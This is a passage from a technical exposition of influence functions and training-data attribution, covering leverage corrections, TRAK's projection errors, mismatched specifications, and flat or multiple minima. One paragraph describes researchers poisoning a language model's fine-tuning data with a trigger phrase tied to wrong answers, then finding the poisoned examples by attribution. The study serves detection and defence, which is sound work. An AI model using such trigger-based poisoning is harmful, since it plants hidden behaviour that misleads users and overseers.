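| Task | Parameters $d$ | Training points $n$ | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
| Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Cars or trucks | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
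| Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Spam or ordinary emails | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 | 0.013 |

On the first five tasks, they removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training points and retrained. Some groups were random, some were clusters of similar inputs, and others came from the points with the highest or lowest scores. They compared estimated and actual changes in test predictions, in test loss, and in the loss on the full training set, including the removed points. Summed scores usually fell well short of the actual change. Rescaled influence agreed closely with the Newton step and, in nearly every case, with retraining. They judged the agreement from scatter plots and did not calculate an error statistic.

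They varied the number of parameters per point on the film reviews by keeping the 512 parameters and drawing smaller and smaller random samples. With many reviews, the two estimates were almost the same. As the samples shrank, the plain scores became less accurate, while rescaled influence mostly stayed accurate. On the dogs and fish, where there are more parameters than images, they varied the penalty instead. Rescaled influence was accurate even under a weak penalty, where the plain scores were not. Both results fit the leverage formula, since fewer points raise the average leverage and a stronger penalty lowers it.

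The plain scores got the order of the groups wrong on the cats and dogs data, even though it had one of the lowest values of $d/n$ in the table. Each way of choosing groups produced a different relationship between score and effect, so some groups with larger summed scores had smaller effects. Rescaled influence was still accurate. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why scores often rank groups well despite understating their effects, a question that Koh and colleagues had left open. The scores rank groups correctly when most points need about the same correction, but not when the correction differs between groups.

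In classification, the corrections may vary even among inputs of similar size, because the points the model classifies with little confidence have most of the total leverage.

Mislabelled points can be among those that need a large correction. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image of a car or truck to the training set with the wrong label and retrained. They then estimated how much removing it would change the model's logit for that image, and repeated this for other images. The plain scores tended to understate the change, while rescaled influence came much closer. In the one-parameter logistic model, a mislabelled point's input had to be 20 times larger than the others for the plain score to miss most of its effect. With thousands of parameters, an ordinary photograph can have enough leverage for the score to miss some of its effect. Someone searching for bad data by plain score could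 therefore overlook a mislabelled photograph, though Rubinstein and Hopkins don't expect rescaled influence to stop every deliberate attack either.

### Where rescaling does not help

Rescaling corrects each point only for its own leverage, so it still misses points that mask each other, such as the two copies of $(6,0)$. The theoretical guarantee for rescaled influence assumes that different points have small cross-leverages, which excludes such cases.

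When that assumption holds, the guarantee covers fairly large groups. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, an informal calculation by Rubinstein and Hopkins suggests that rescaled influence stays close to the Newton step as long as $k$ is much smaller than $n/\sqrt d$. Giordano and colleagues' guarantee for plain scores requires $k$ below about $n/d^2$. With a million points and 100 parameters, $n/\sqrt d$ is 100,000 and $n/d^2$ is 100.

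For a large random group of $k$ removed points, summing the single-point Newton steps leaves a relative error of about $k/n$, because each step removes only one point's curvature from the Hessian, while the true refit loses the curvature of all $k$. Rubinstein and Hopkins show this in their later paper and correct it by multiplying the sum by $n/(n-k)$. On simulated data with 65,536 points and 512 parameters, and on the film reviews, this double rescaling was about as accurate as the full Newton step and much more accurate than plain scores or single rescaling. In the simulation, $d$ was twice $\sqrt n$, so the advantage also appeared outside the range their theorem covers.

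Rescaling also doesn't account for the change in the other points' curvature, which was the main source of error in the one-parameter model when positives were rare. Rubinstein and Hopkins report visible errors on the sound recordings and on some of the reduced sets of film reviews. Their method still needs the inverse Hessian, which rules it out for very large models.

### Estimating influence in fewer dimensions

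One way around the inverse Hessian is to replace the large model with a small one. TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in three steps:

1. It approximates the model's output by a linear function of the parameters near their fitted values. Each training point's input is now the gradient of the output at that point, a vector of $d$ numbers.
2. It multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which reduces the $d$ numbers to a much smaller number $m$ while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients.
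3. It applies the single-point Newton step to the resulting regression with $m$ inputs, which only requires inverting an $m\times m$ matrix.

In practice, TRAK leaves out the division by $1-h_i$ and averages its results over several trained models. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, analysed the full formula to find how much error each step adds. They assume that the data come from a model of the same form as the fitted one, and that $n$ and $d$ are large, with $d$ below $n$. Their results depend on $b$, the length of the true parameter vector, which they expect to be large. They scale the inputs so that predictions stay an ordinary size as $b$ grows.

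They compare two extremes. In the related case, the query is the training point itself. In the unrelated case, the query is independent of the training data. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the orders of magnitude are:

| Quantity | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| True removal effect on the output | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from the linear approximation | $b^2/n$ | $b/n$ |
| Error from using one Newton step | $b^2/n^{3/2}$ | $b/n^{3/2}$ |
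| Estimate after projection to $m$ dimensions | $\dfrac{b^2}{n}\cdot\dfrac md$ | $\dfrac bn\cdot\sqrt{\dfrac md}$ |

The linear approximation can be wrong by as much as the effect it estimates, so TRAK's values don't reliably measure the size of an effect. In an ordinary linear or logistic regression, this approximation is exact because the output is already linear in the parameters. The Newton step adds almost no error, as was true for ordinary points in the small models.

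A point's influence on its own output depends on its leverage. By the identity for leverages, projection reduces their sum from $d$ to $m$, so their average shrinks by the factor $m/d$. A point's influence on an unrelated query is roughly a sum of terms with random signs, one for each dimension. Such a sum grows like the square root of the number of terms, so projection shrinks it only by $\sqrt{m/d}$.

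Projection shrinks large influences more than small ones. A related point has about $b$ times the influence of an unrelated one before projection, and about $b\sqrt{m/d}$ times afterwards. To distinguish related points from unrelated ones, $m$ has to be much larger than $d/b^2$.

Tong and colleagues checked this on a three-class model with 200 parameters. The table compares a small influence among the related pairs with a large one among the unrelated pairs, ignoring signs. A ratio above 1 means that at least 95% of the related influences are larger than at least 95% of the unrelated ones:

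| Estimate | 5th percentile, related | 95th percentile, unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True removal effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linear approximation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| TRAK, 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| TRAK, 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| TRAK, 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| TRAK, 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The linear approximation makes the related influences 60% to 80% too large, and projecting to 100 dimensions then roughly halves them. The final values are closer to the true effects than those from the linear approximation alone, but only because the two errors partly cancel.

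Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK loses the exact ranking of training points but can still separate large influences from small ones. Whether it can separate them depends on the number of dimensions. In their experiment, the two groups already overlap at 50 dimensions, and the correlation with the true effects is also lower. Averaging over $M$ independent models helps, because $Mm$ then only needs to be much larger than $d/b^2$. However, TRAK averages the residuals separately from the rest of the formula, which leaves an error in the values that more models don't remove.

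Most useful queries lie between the two extremes. If the query's input has a correlation of $\alpha$ with a training point's input, both the influence and the errors shrink by a factor of about $\alpha$, so a weakly related point is harder to tell from an unrelated one. The theorems don't cover models with more parameters than training points. Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of that case, with an L2 penalty.

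### How much data the score needs

So far we have asked how well a score predicts the effect of removing a point from one particular dataset. A point's score also depends on the rest of the data. If we drew a new sample from the same population and added the same point, the fitted parameters and the Hessian would both change.

The sample mean shows how large this variation is. The score of an observation $x$ is $(m-x)/n$, where $m$ is again the sample mean. From one sample to the next, $m$ varies by about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. A typical observation is about $\sigma$ away from the mean, so its score varies by about $1/\sqrt n$ of its size. With 100 observations, the score varies by about 10%, but it understates the removal effect by only 1%.

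Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, extended this to models with many parameters, including linear and logistic regression. They compared the score, multiplied by $n$, with the value it would have if we knew the whole population. Under conditions that keep the Hessian from changing too quickly, the squared difference is at most of order

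$$\frac{d_\star^2}{n},$$

where $d_\star$ is the effective dimension. They measure the difference relative to the curvature of the loss, so that it doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. The bound also contains a factor that grows when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, and a logarithmic dependence on the actual number of parameters.

The effective dimension $d_\star$ compares how much the gradients vary between data points with the curvature of the loss. If the model is correct and we fit it by maximum likelihood, the two match and $d_\star$ equals $d$. If the model is wrong, $d_\star$ can be much smaller or much larger than $d$, so we may not be able to tell from the number of parameters how much data we need to estimate the scores accurately.

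The squared size of a typical score, measured in the same way, is $d_\star$. Dividing the bound by this gives a relative error of about $\sqrt{d_\star/n}$. For a correct model with 1,000 training points, that is about 10% with 10 parameters and 32% with 100, ignoring constants. The average shortfall from leverage in the same models is 1% and 10%. A score can therefore be a good estimate of the effect of removing a point from this dataset and still differ noticeably from the score the same point would get in another dataset.

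Sampling error also limits how precisely a score is worth computing. For large models, programs usually solve for $H^{-1}g_i$ step by step instead of inverting the Hessian. Fisher and colleagues show that the squared error from stopping early adds to the squared sampling error, up to a constant factor. If the aim is to estimate the population value, further steps bring little benefit once the error from stopping early is well below the sampling error.

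In slides on the paper, Fisher and colleagues report that the squared difference fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$ in simulated regressions, in data on a cash-transfer programme and in a study of Medicaid in Oregon. The population value was harder to approximate for classification than for regression. They also tried two language models, averaging over only five data points for each. The difference fell as the training sample grew for a model that answered factual questions, but not for GPT-2, which they trained to continue passages from Wikipedia.

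## Which question does the score answer?

Two methods can rank the same training points differently even if neither makes an error, because they may compute different things. To define a training point's influence, we must choose which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the data, and how the model responds to that change. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, call these choices a specification. They distinguish a mismatch between specifications from approximation error, the gap between an estimate and the exact value under one specification.

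For the removal effect, we make two of the choices by dropping the point entirely and refitting the model until it reaches its new minimum. Other choices are just as legitimate and can give very different exact answers.

### The measured behaviour

The five-point regression predicts 0.48 at the input 6. If a query there has a target of 0.48, the model fits it perfectly, so the query's squared loss and the gradient of that loss are both zero. The influence score multiplies this gradient by the estimated parameter change, so every training point gets a score of zero for the query's loss. Yet removing the outlier $(6,0)$ moves the prediction from 0.48 to 6 and raises the loss from 0 to 15.2.

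| Training point removed | Exact change in the prediction | Exact change in the query's loss | Score for the query's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −3) | −0.248 | 0.031 | 0 |
| (−2, −2) | −0.013 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.049 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | −0.300 | 0.045 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | 5.52 | 15.2 | 0 |

The outlier has the largest effect on both behaviours. If we sort the other four points from the largest increase to the largest decrease, their order for the prediction is the exact reverse of their order for the loss. Removing any of the four lowers the prediction, and any movement away from 0.48 raises the loss. These effects are exact, so a better approximation would not make the two orders agree.

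The zeros in the last column are a separate problem, which does come from approximation. As with the sample mean, the score replaces a curved loss with a straight line, and here that line is flat. Koh and colleagues recommend measuring a behaviour with little curvature, such as the prediction, where possible. If we remove the outlier and put the estimated new parameters into the loss, as we did for the mean, we get 0.098. That is still far too small, because the outlier's leverage is 0.92. The Newton step gives the correct 15.2.

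Li and colleagues prove that the exact ranking of training points for a query is the same under two behaviours if one behaviour is a strictly increasing function of the other. In logistic regression with two classes, a query's loss depends only on its logit, so ranking points by how much they raise the loss gives the same order as ranking them by how much they lower the correct label's logit.

With three or more classes, the loss depends on all the logits. Suppose a query has logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. If removing a training point changes them to 2.1, 1.5 and 0, the correct class's logit rises, but its probability falls from 0.67 to 0.60, so the loss increases.

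Even with two classes, the agreement holds only for one query at a time. When we sum the losses of many queries, each query's contribution to a score is proportional to its residual, so the badly predicted queries dominate. Summing their correct-label logits instead gives every query the same weight and can produce a different ranking.

### The change to the data

The linear regression formula for removing a fraction $u$ of a point's weight also covers adding weight. With $u=-1$, which adds a second copy of a point with leverage $h$, the parameters change by

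$$-\frac{\text{influence score}}{1+h}.$$

Removing $(6,0)$ raises the slope by 0.72, but adding a copy lowers it by only 0.03. The score, 0.058, is much smaller than the effect of removing the point and nearly twice the effect of adding a copy. Koh and colleagues note that scores that underestimate the effect of removing a group also tend to overestimate the effect of adding one.

The ranking can change as well. When the outlier is at $(60,0)$, removing it changes the slope more than removing any other point. But duplicating it changes the slope by only 0.0006, less than duplicating any other point would. The influence score ranked this outlier last, which is right for duplicating a record but badly wrong for deleting one.

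The timing of a change can matter too. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider models trained on one dataset and then on another. One might ask what would happen if a point were missing from the first stage. Influence functions cannot represent this because they treat all the data as a single set and assume the final parameters are optimal for it.

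### The response of the model

After we change the data, we can refit the model completely or train it for only a few steps. Suppose the Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and the gradient of the measured behaviour is $(1,1)$. Point A's loss has gradient $(10,0)$ and point B's has gradient $(0,1)$.

A single step of gradient descent moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient, so the estimated effect of removing a point is the step size times the inner product of the point's gradient and the behaviour's gradient. This inner product is 10 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first.

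If we refit completely, the inverse Hessian divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in that direction:

$$\text{A: }\frac{10}{100}=0.1,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{1}{1}=1.$$

Now B ranks first. A pushes the parameters harder, but the new minimum in that direction is very close. B's weaker push moves them ten times as far before the other points stop them.

We can see the order change if we ignore the small change in curvature that the removal causes. With a step size of 0.01, removing A has its full effect of 0.1 after one step. Removing B has an effect of 0.01 after one step, and each further step covers 1% of the remaining distance. B overtakes A at the eleventh step. The right ranking therefore depends on how long we intend to train.

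Damping has a similar effect. Adding 10 to both diagonal entries makes the two scores equal, at 0.091, and any larger amount puts A first. Heavy damping therefore moves the ranking towards the one from a single gradient step. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, suggest using damping to interpolate between the two.

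Wei and colleagues consider people who download a finished model and cannot repeat its training. These people can't measure how much a training point contributed to the model, but they can measure how sensitive the finished model is to that point. Wei and colleagues measured this sensitivity by training neural networks further, leaving out one training point at a time, and averaging over 100 random orders of the data. They then compared the resulting changes in query loss with several estimates. Gradient inner products often matched best at first but got worse as training continued, much as the example with A and B would suggest. Several inverse-Hessian estimates held steady or improved, but never matched as well as the inner products did at their best. All the estimates were much less accurate on images and text than on tabular data.

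### Changing one choice at a time

Li and colleagues measured how much each choice matters in a model where they could compute the answers accurately. They fitted a ten-class logistic regression with an L2 penalty to 20,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The loss was strongly convex, and they ran the fit until the gradient was smaller than $10^{-12}$. For each of 1,000 queries, they ranked 1,000 training images, changing one part of the specification at a time. They repeated this with three random seeds.

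They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. They also reported the overlap between the top 5% of images in each ranking, and how often the two effects had the same sign.

| Comparison | Kendall's $\tau$ | Overlap in top 5% | Same sign |
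|---|---|---|---|
| Query loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Query loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.934 | 0.820 |
| Query loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.792 | 0.569 |
| Removal and added weight of 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.784 |
| Removal and added weight of 0.0001 | 0.964 | 0.899 | 0.782 |
| Removal and added weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.775 |
| Removal and added weight of 0.01 | 0.842 | 0.683 | 0.763 |
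| Removal and added weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.749 |
| One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.914 | 0.992 |
| One gradient step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.384 | 0.517 |

The hard margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. The soft margin replaces that maximum with a smooth version and equals the log-odds of the correct class, so it ranks images exactly as the loss does. The correct class's logit alone leaves out the other classes, and it agrees with the loss on the direction of an effect only 57% of the time, barely more often than chance.

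If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, as is common, each image has a weight of 0.00005, so an added weight of 0.1 amounts to 2,000 extra copies of one image. For changes about the size of one image, removal and addition rank the images almost identically, so much of the disagreement further down the table comes from the size of the change. Even at the smallest added weight, the signs agree for only 78% of images. A small shift shared by all the effects could explain this, because it would flip the signs of effects near zero without changing their order.

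The choice of response matters most. One gradient step and five steps give nearly the same ranking, but the rankings from one step and from re-optimisation are almost unrelated. Here re-optimisation means the inverse-Hessian response to an infinitesimal change, with damping of 0.01. The example with A and B shows how such a difference can arise when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

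In a second set of comparisons, Li and colleagues kept the specification fixed and varied the size of the change. For gradient steps, they compared the first-order estimate with the exact result of one step, using step sizes from 0.01 to 1. As the step grew, the rankings agreed less when the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, but they still agreed well when it was the logit, which is linear in the parameters. For re-optimisation, they compared the inverse-Hessian estimate with a full refit after adding weight to an image. Agreement again fell as the added weight grew from 0.00001 to 0.1. The inverse-Hessian estimate is the same straight-line extrapolation that failed for high-leverage points in linear regression.

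They repeated the comparisons on a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 photographs. Most of the results were similar, with a $\tau$ of 0.501 between loss and logit and 0.058 between one step and re-optimisation. But removing an image and adding weight to it now gave unrelated rankings, and the two effects had the same sign for at most 11% of images. Unfinished training may be part of the reason. If a network is not at a minimum, further training changes it whatever we do to one image. This shared change can be much larger than the image's own effect, so Wei and colleagues subtract it.

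### Comparing methods

If two methods have the same specification and rank the points differently, at least one of them is inaccurate. We can't infer anything about accuracy from the disagreement alone if their specifications differ. Li and colleagues therefore argue for testing each method against an exact reference with the same specification. A gradient inner product that ranks A above B is correct for one training step, but a test based on complete refitting would mark it wrong.

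People can use this argument to excuse too much. Li and colleagues classify influence functions as estimates for an infinitesimal change in weight. Under that specification, the influence score has no error in the small models, and its failure on the outlier at $(60,0)$ counts as a mismatch with the question rather than an approximation error. This relabelling doesn't help someone who wants to know what happens when they delete a record. The specification has to come from the decision that person faces, and a mismatch with it is as harmful as an approximation error of the same size.

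Common tests of attribution methods, including two that Bae and colleagues use, differ in the same way. For the linear datamodelling score, they retrain the model on random subsets of the data and check whether summed attribution scores rank the outcomes correctly, so the result depends on the scores of all the training points. In the other test, they remove the points with the highest scores for a query and check whether the retrained model misclassifies that query, so the result depends only on the points at the top.

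*From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) includes a case where two tests favour different methods. The models were pretrained on synthetic tables from known sources. When the researchers removed the top-ranked data and retrained, influence scores did best. For one behaviour, however, TracIn, which adds up gradient inner products over saved stages of training, was better at finding data from the matching source. Its top 5% contained 1.81 times as much of that data as expected by chance, compared with 1.60 times for influence scores.

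### When only the top few points matter

Many users only want a short list of training points to inspect, so some mismatches may not matter to them. In the FashionMNIST experiment, the top 5% is 50 images. Switching from query loss to the hard margin keeps about 47 of them, and switching to the logit keeps about 40, even though the logit's ranking of all 1,000 images is very different. In the five-point regression, $(6,0)$ also comes first for both the prediction and the loss, while the other points change places.

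A high $\tau$ doesn't guarantee a similar list, though. The comparison between removal and an added weight of 0.001 has a $\tau$ of 0.914, compared with 0.408 for the logit, but the top 5% overlaps by 79% in both cases. Someone who needs a short list should therefore check the overlap directly. Replacing one gradient step with re-optimisation keeps only about 19 of the 50 images, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

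The choice of behaviour can also make a short list of training examples much less useful. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs, a fifth of which had wrong labels, and searched for the errors using correctly labelled images as queries. When they ranked the training images with TracIn, 54% of the top tenth had wrong labels if they measured the queries' loss, and 83% did if they measured the correct class's logit. No behaviour was best for every method. For an estimate based on the inverse Hessian, switching from the loss to the logit lowered the figure from 65% to 49%, while switching to the hard margin raised it to 78%.

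They found a larger difference in Qwen3-8B, a language model that they fine-tuned on 5,000 science questions with explanations and answers. They poisoned 500 of these examples by pairing a trigger phrase in a particular context with a wrong answer, leaving the explanation unchanged. The model then gave the wrong answer on 81% of new questions with the trigger and context. When they used TracIn to rank the training examples by their influence on the logit of the wrong answer, the top 500 included 84% of the poisoned examples. Retraining without those 500 cut the rate of wrong answers to 5%, the same rate as after removing every poisoned example. When they ranked the examples by their influence on the loss on the explanation instead, the top 500 included only 11% of the poisoned examples, and retraining without them left the rate at 80%.

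## What happens when the minimum is flat or not unique?

Most of the models so far had one best fit, and their losses curved upward in every direction around it. A neural network's loss, however, has many minima, and around a typical one it doesn't curve at all in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. In a large network these problems occur together, but with one or two parameters we can study each alone.

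### A valley of equal solutions

The smallest linear network with two layers predicts $\hat y=abx$, so the slope of its line is the product of two parameters. Suppose we train it on the points $(0.6,1)$ and $(0.8,0.5)$, whose squared inputs add up to 1. The best slope is 1, and every pair $(a,b)$ with $ab=1$ achieves it. These minima form a curved valley that contains both $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

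With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient of point $i$'s loss and the Hessian anywhere in the valley are

$$g_i=-x_ie_i\begin{pmatrix}b\\a\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

$H$ has rank one, so its determinant is zero. The loss has curvature $a^2+b^2$ in the direction $(b,a)$, which crosses the valley, and none in the direction $(a,-b)$, which runs along it. The score formula is undefined here because it uses $H^{-1}$, which doesn't exist.

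No formula can tell us how removing a point changes $a$ and $b$ individually, because that change is undefined. Without the first point, the best slope is $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and any pair with that product is a valid refit. We could end up at about $(0.79,0.79)$ or at $(10,0.0625)$. But every refit has the same product, so the effect on $ab$ is exactly $-0.375$.

The score for the product is well defined too. We can replace the inverse with the pseudoinverse $H^+$, which inverts the Hessian in directions with curvature and ignores the others. The gradient of the product is $(b,a)$, which has no component along the valley, so we lose nothing by ignoring that direction:

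$$\begin{pmatrix}b&a\end{pmatrix}H^{+}g_i=-\frac{x_ie_i}{\sum_jx_j^2}.$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ have dropped out, leaving the linear regression score for the slope of a line through the origin. For the first point, this score is $-0.24$. The point's leverage is 0.36, so dividing the score by $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$ gives the exact effect of $-0.375$.

### What damping does to the score

The usual remedy for a Hessian without an inverse is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. In the valley, this multiplies the score for the product by

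$$\frac{a^2+b^2}{a^2+b^2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the first point's score depends on where in the valley training ended:

| Fitted parameters | Score without damping | Score with damping 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.24 | −0.160 | 0.667 |
| (10, 0.1) | −0.24 | −0.238 | 0.990 |

Only the damped scores differ between the two models, which make identical predictions on every input and would still do so after we removed the point and refitted them.

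Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, point out that damping is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty centred at the fitted parameters. The penalty in logistic regression, by contrast, pulled the parameters towards zero and was part of the training. A damped score therefore estimates the result of a refit that penalises movement away from the current parameters. To change the product by a small amount $\delta$, the parameters have to move at least $0.71\delta$ from $(1,1)$ but only $0.1\delta$ from $(10,0.1)$, so the same penalty suppresses the change more at $(1,1)$. Bae, Ng and colleagues built the proximal Bregman objective, their account of what scores estimate in neural networks, on a penalised refit of this kind.

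In this model, damping shrinks every training point's score by the same factor, so the ranking at a given solution doesn't change. But score sizes aren't comparable between two training runs, even if the runs produced the same predictions. In models with several curved directions, damping can also change the ranking, as in the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1.

Reducing the damping to 0.01 raises the ratio at $(1,1)$ to 0.995. Such weak damping works here because the curvature across the valley is never below 2. A large network usually has many directions with tiny curvatures, and weak damping lets them dominate the inverse.

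### A minimum with no curvature

In the valley, the direction without curvature didn't affect the predictions. Now suppose the summed training loss is $t^4/4$, where $t$ is the only parameter, and one training point contributes $\varepsilon t$ to it. The minimum is at $t=0$. Removing the point leaves

$$\frac{t^4}{4}-\varepsilon t,$$

which has its minimum at $t=\varepsilon^{1/3}$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, the removal effect is 0.1.

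The second derivative of the loss is $3t^2$, which is zero at the minimum, so the score is $\varepsilon/0$. The pseudoinverse doesn't help, because it ignores the model's only direction and gives a score of zero. If the point has weight $w$, the minimum is at $((1-w)\varepsilon)^{1/3}$. The slope of this curve is infinite at $w=1$, so no first-order score exists. Removing the first 1% of the point's weight produces 22% of the full effect. For the outlier at $(6,0)$ in linear regression, where the tangent was too shallow, removing the first 90% of the weight produced less than half the effect.

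Damping gives a finite score of $\varepsilon/\lambda$, but its size is arbitrary. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, the score is 0.001 with $\lambda=1$ and 10 with $\lambda=0.0001$. The score matches the true effect when $\lambda=0.01$. For a point with $\varepsilon=0.000001$, the true effect is 0.01, but the same damping gives 0.0001, which is 100 times too small. No single value of $\lambda$ works for both points, since the right value is $\varepsilon^{2/3}$.

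The order of the two points is still correct, because the cube root is an increasing function. But the effects aren't additive, since removing two points with the same $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum only 1.26 times as far as removing one.

### Two separate minima

For the third model, the loss is $(t^2-1)^2$ plus a tilt from each of two training points, $0.08t$ from the first and $-0.04t$ from the second. The full loss is

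$$(t^2-1)^2+0.04t.$$

The loss has two minima, one near $-1$ and one near 1, with a hump between them. The net tilt makes the left one slightly lower, so the best fit is $t=-1.005$. Removing the first point reverses the net tilt, which moves the best fit by 2.01, to $t=1.005$.

The curvature at the original fit is 8.12, so the influence score is $0.08/8.12$, or about 0.01. That is 200 times too small as an estimate of how far the lowest minimum moves. But it almost exactly matches the movement of the left minimum, which still exists after the removal and moves by 0.01, from $-1.005$ to $-0.995$.

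Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss downhill from wherever it starts. If we remove the first point and continue training from $-1.005$, the parameter settles at $-0.995$, so the score is right. It is also right if we retrain from the original starting value, unless that value was between $-0.01$ and 0.01. Those starts lead to a different minimum because removing the point moves the top of the hump from 0.01 to $-0.01$. The answer of 2.01 is correct if we search for the global minimum each time, but nobody does that with a large network.

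Neither number describes what happens if we retrain from a random start. About half of all starts lead to each minimum, so the parameter may move by about 2 even if the data doesn't change.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) calls it a misconception that influence functions require a convex loss. If a loss has several minima and each is strict, meaning the loss is lower there than at any nearby point, the score predicts how the minimum where training ended will shift.

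The model must have reached that minimum, though. Suppose training stops early at $t=-0.5$, where the curvature is $-1$. The score is then $-0.08$, although removing the first point pushes the parameter to the right. Damping of 2 changes the score to 0.08, which has the correct sign, but damping of 1.01 changes it to 8. When the curvature is negative, the size of a damped score depends mostly on the damping we choose.

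### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer and colleagues avoid the inverse Hessian altogether. Instead of one fitted value, they consider a probability distribution over parameters, with density

$$p_w(\theta)\propto e^{-L_w(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta),$$

where $L_w$ is the training loss with weight $w$ on point $i$, and $\pi$ is a prior. If each loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, this is the Bayesian posterior. They measure how the average of a behaviour $f$ over this distribution responds to the weight. Differentiating the average gives

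$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb E_w[f]=-\operatorname{Cov}_w(\ell_i,f).$$

Raising the weight on point $i$ lowers the probability of parameters that fit it badly. If $f$ tends to be high at those parameters, its average falls. Removal lowers the weight by 1, so the estimated removal effect is $\operatorname{Cov}(\ell_i,f)$. Kreer and colleagues call the derivative itself the Bayesian influence function, so their sign is the opposite of the one here.

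If the loss has a single minimum with an invertible Hessian, the posterior is close to a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$ when there is a lot of data. To leading order, both $\ell_i$ and $f$ change linearly over such a narrow distribution, so their covariance is

$$\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i,$$

which is the ordinary influence score. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(H_fH^{-1}H_iH^{-1})$, where $H_f$ and $H_i$ are the Hessians of $f$ and $\ell_i$. The score shrinks like $1/n$ as the dataset grows, and this term shrinks like $1/n^2$.

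In linear regression with a flat prior and unit noise variance, the covariance exactly equals the influence score for any prediction or parameter, so it understates the effects of high-leverage points by the same amount as the influence score does.

The Bayesian estimate differs from the score when the behaviour is a loss. In the five-point regression, every training point had a score of zero for the query whose target was 0.48. The Bayesian estimate for removing the outlier at $(6,0)$ is 0.42, which comes from the second-order term. The actual increase in the query's loss at the fitted parameters is 15.2. The estimate reflects how removing the outlier widens the posterior, which raises the average loss on the query even if the posterior's centre doesn't move, so it isn't an approximation of the actual increase.

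### Keeping the posterior near the trained model

Nobody can compute averages over every setting of a network's parameters, and people usually care about the particular model they trained. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a normal distribution centred at the trained parameters $\hat\theta$. This change adds $\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss in the exponent, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the distribution closer to the trained model. They prove that the leading term of this local version is the damped influence score, with $\gamma$ as the damping.

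The valley is infinitely long, so without a prior the density has an infinite total, and some localisation is unavoidable. With $\gamma=1$, numerical integration gives the first point a local estimate of $-0.16$ when evaluated at $(1,1)$ and $-0.24$ at $(10,0.1)$, the same as the damped scores to two digits. The local Bayesian estimate therefore also depends on where in the valley training ended. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses the method at successive stages of training. As a suitable precaution, it treats each score as local to one saved model and compares two versions of a training example only at the same stage.

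In the quartic model, the variance of $t$ under the density $e^{-t^4/4}$ is 0.676, so the estimated effect of removing the point is $0.676\,\varepsilon$, or about 0.0007 when $\varepsilon=0.001$. The minimum moves by 0.1, almost 150 times as far. The estimate is accurate for the posterior average, which barely moves because the distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.8 and removing the point tilts it only slightly.

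We can narrow the distribution by multiplying the loss by a number $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, before taking the exponential. The estimated removal effect is then $\beta$ times the covariance, which here equals $0.676\,\varepsilon\sqrt\beta$. As $\beta$ increases, the distribution narrows around the minimum and the estimate grows without limit, approaching the infinite score we started with. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) describes the local method as well-defined even when the Hessian has no inverse. That is true for any fixed $\beta$ and $\gamma$, but in this model the size of the answer depends on the choice of $\beta$. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that both settings are part of what the method measures, and that there is not yet a rigorous way to choose them.

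With two minima, the posterior has two peaks. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, split the covariance for such a posterior into two parts. The first is the average covariance within each peak. The second comes from probability moving between the peaks:

$$\pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U}-\mu_{i,V})(\mu_{f,U}-\mu_{f,V}).$$

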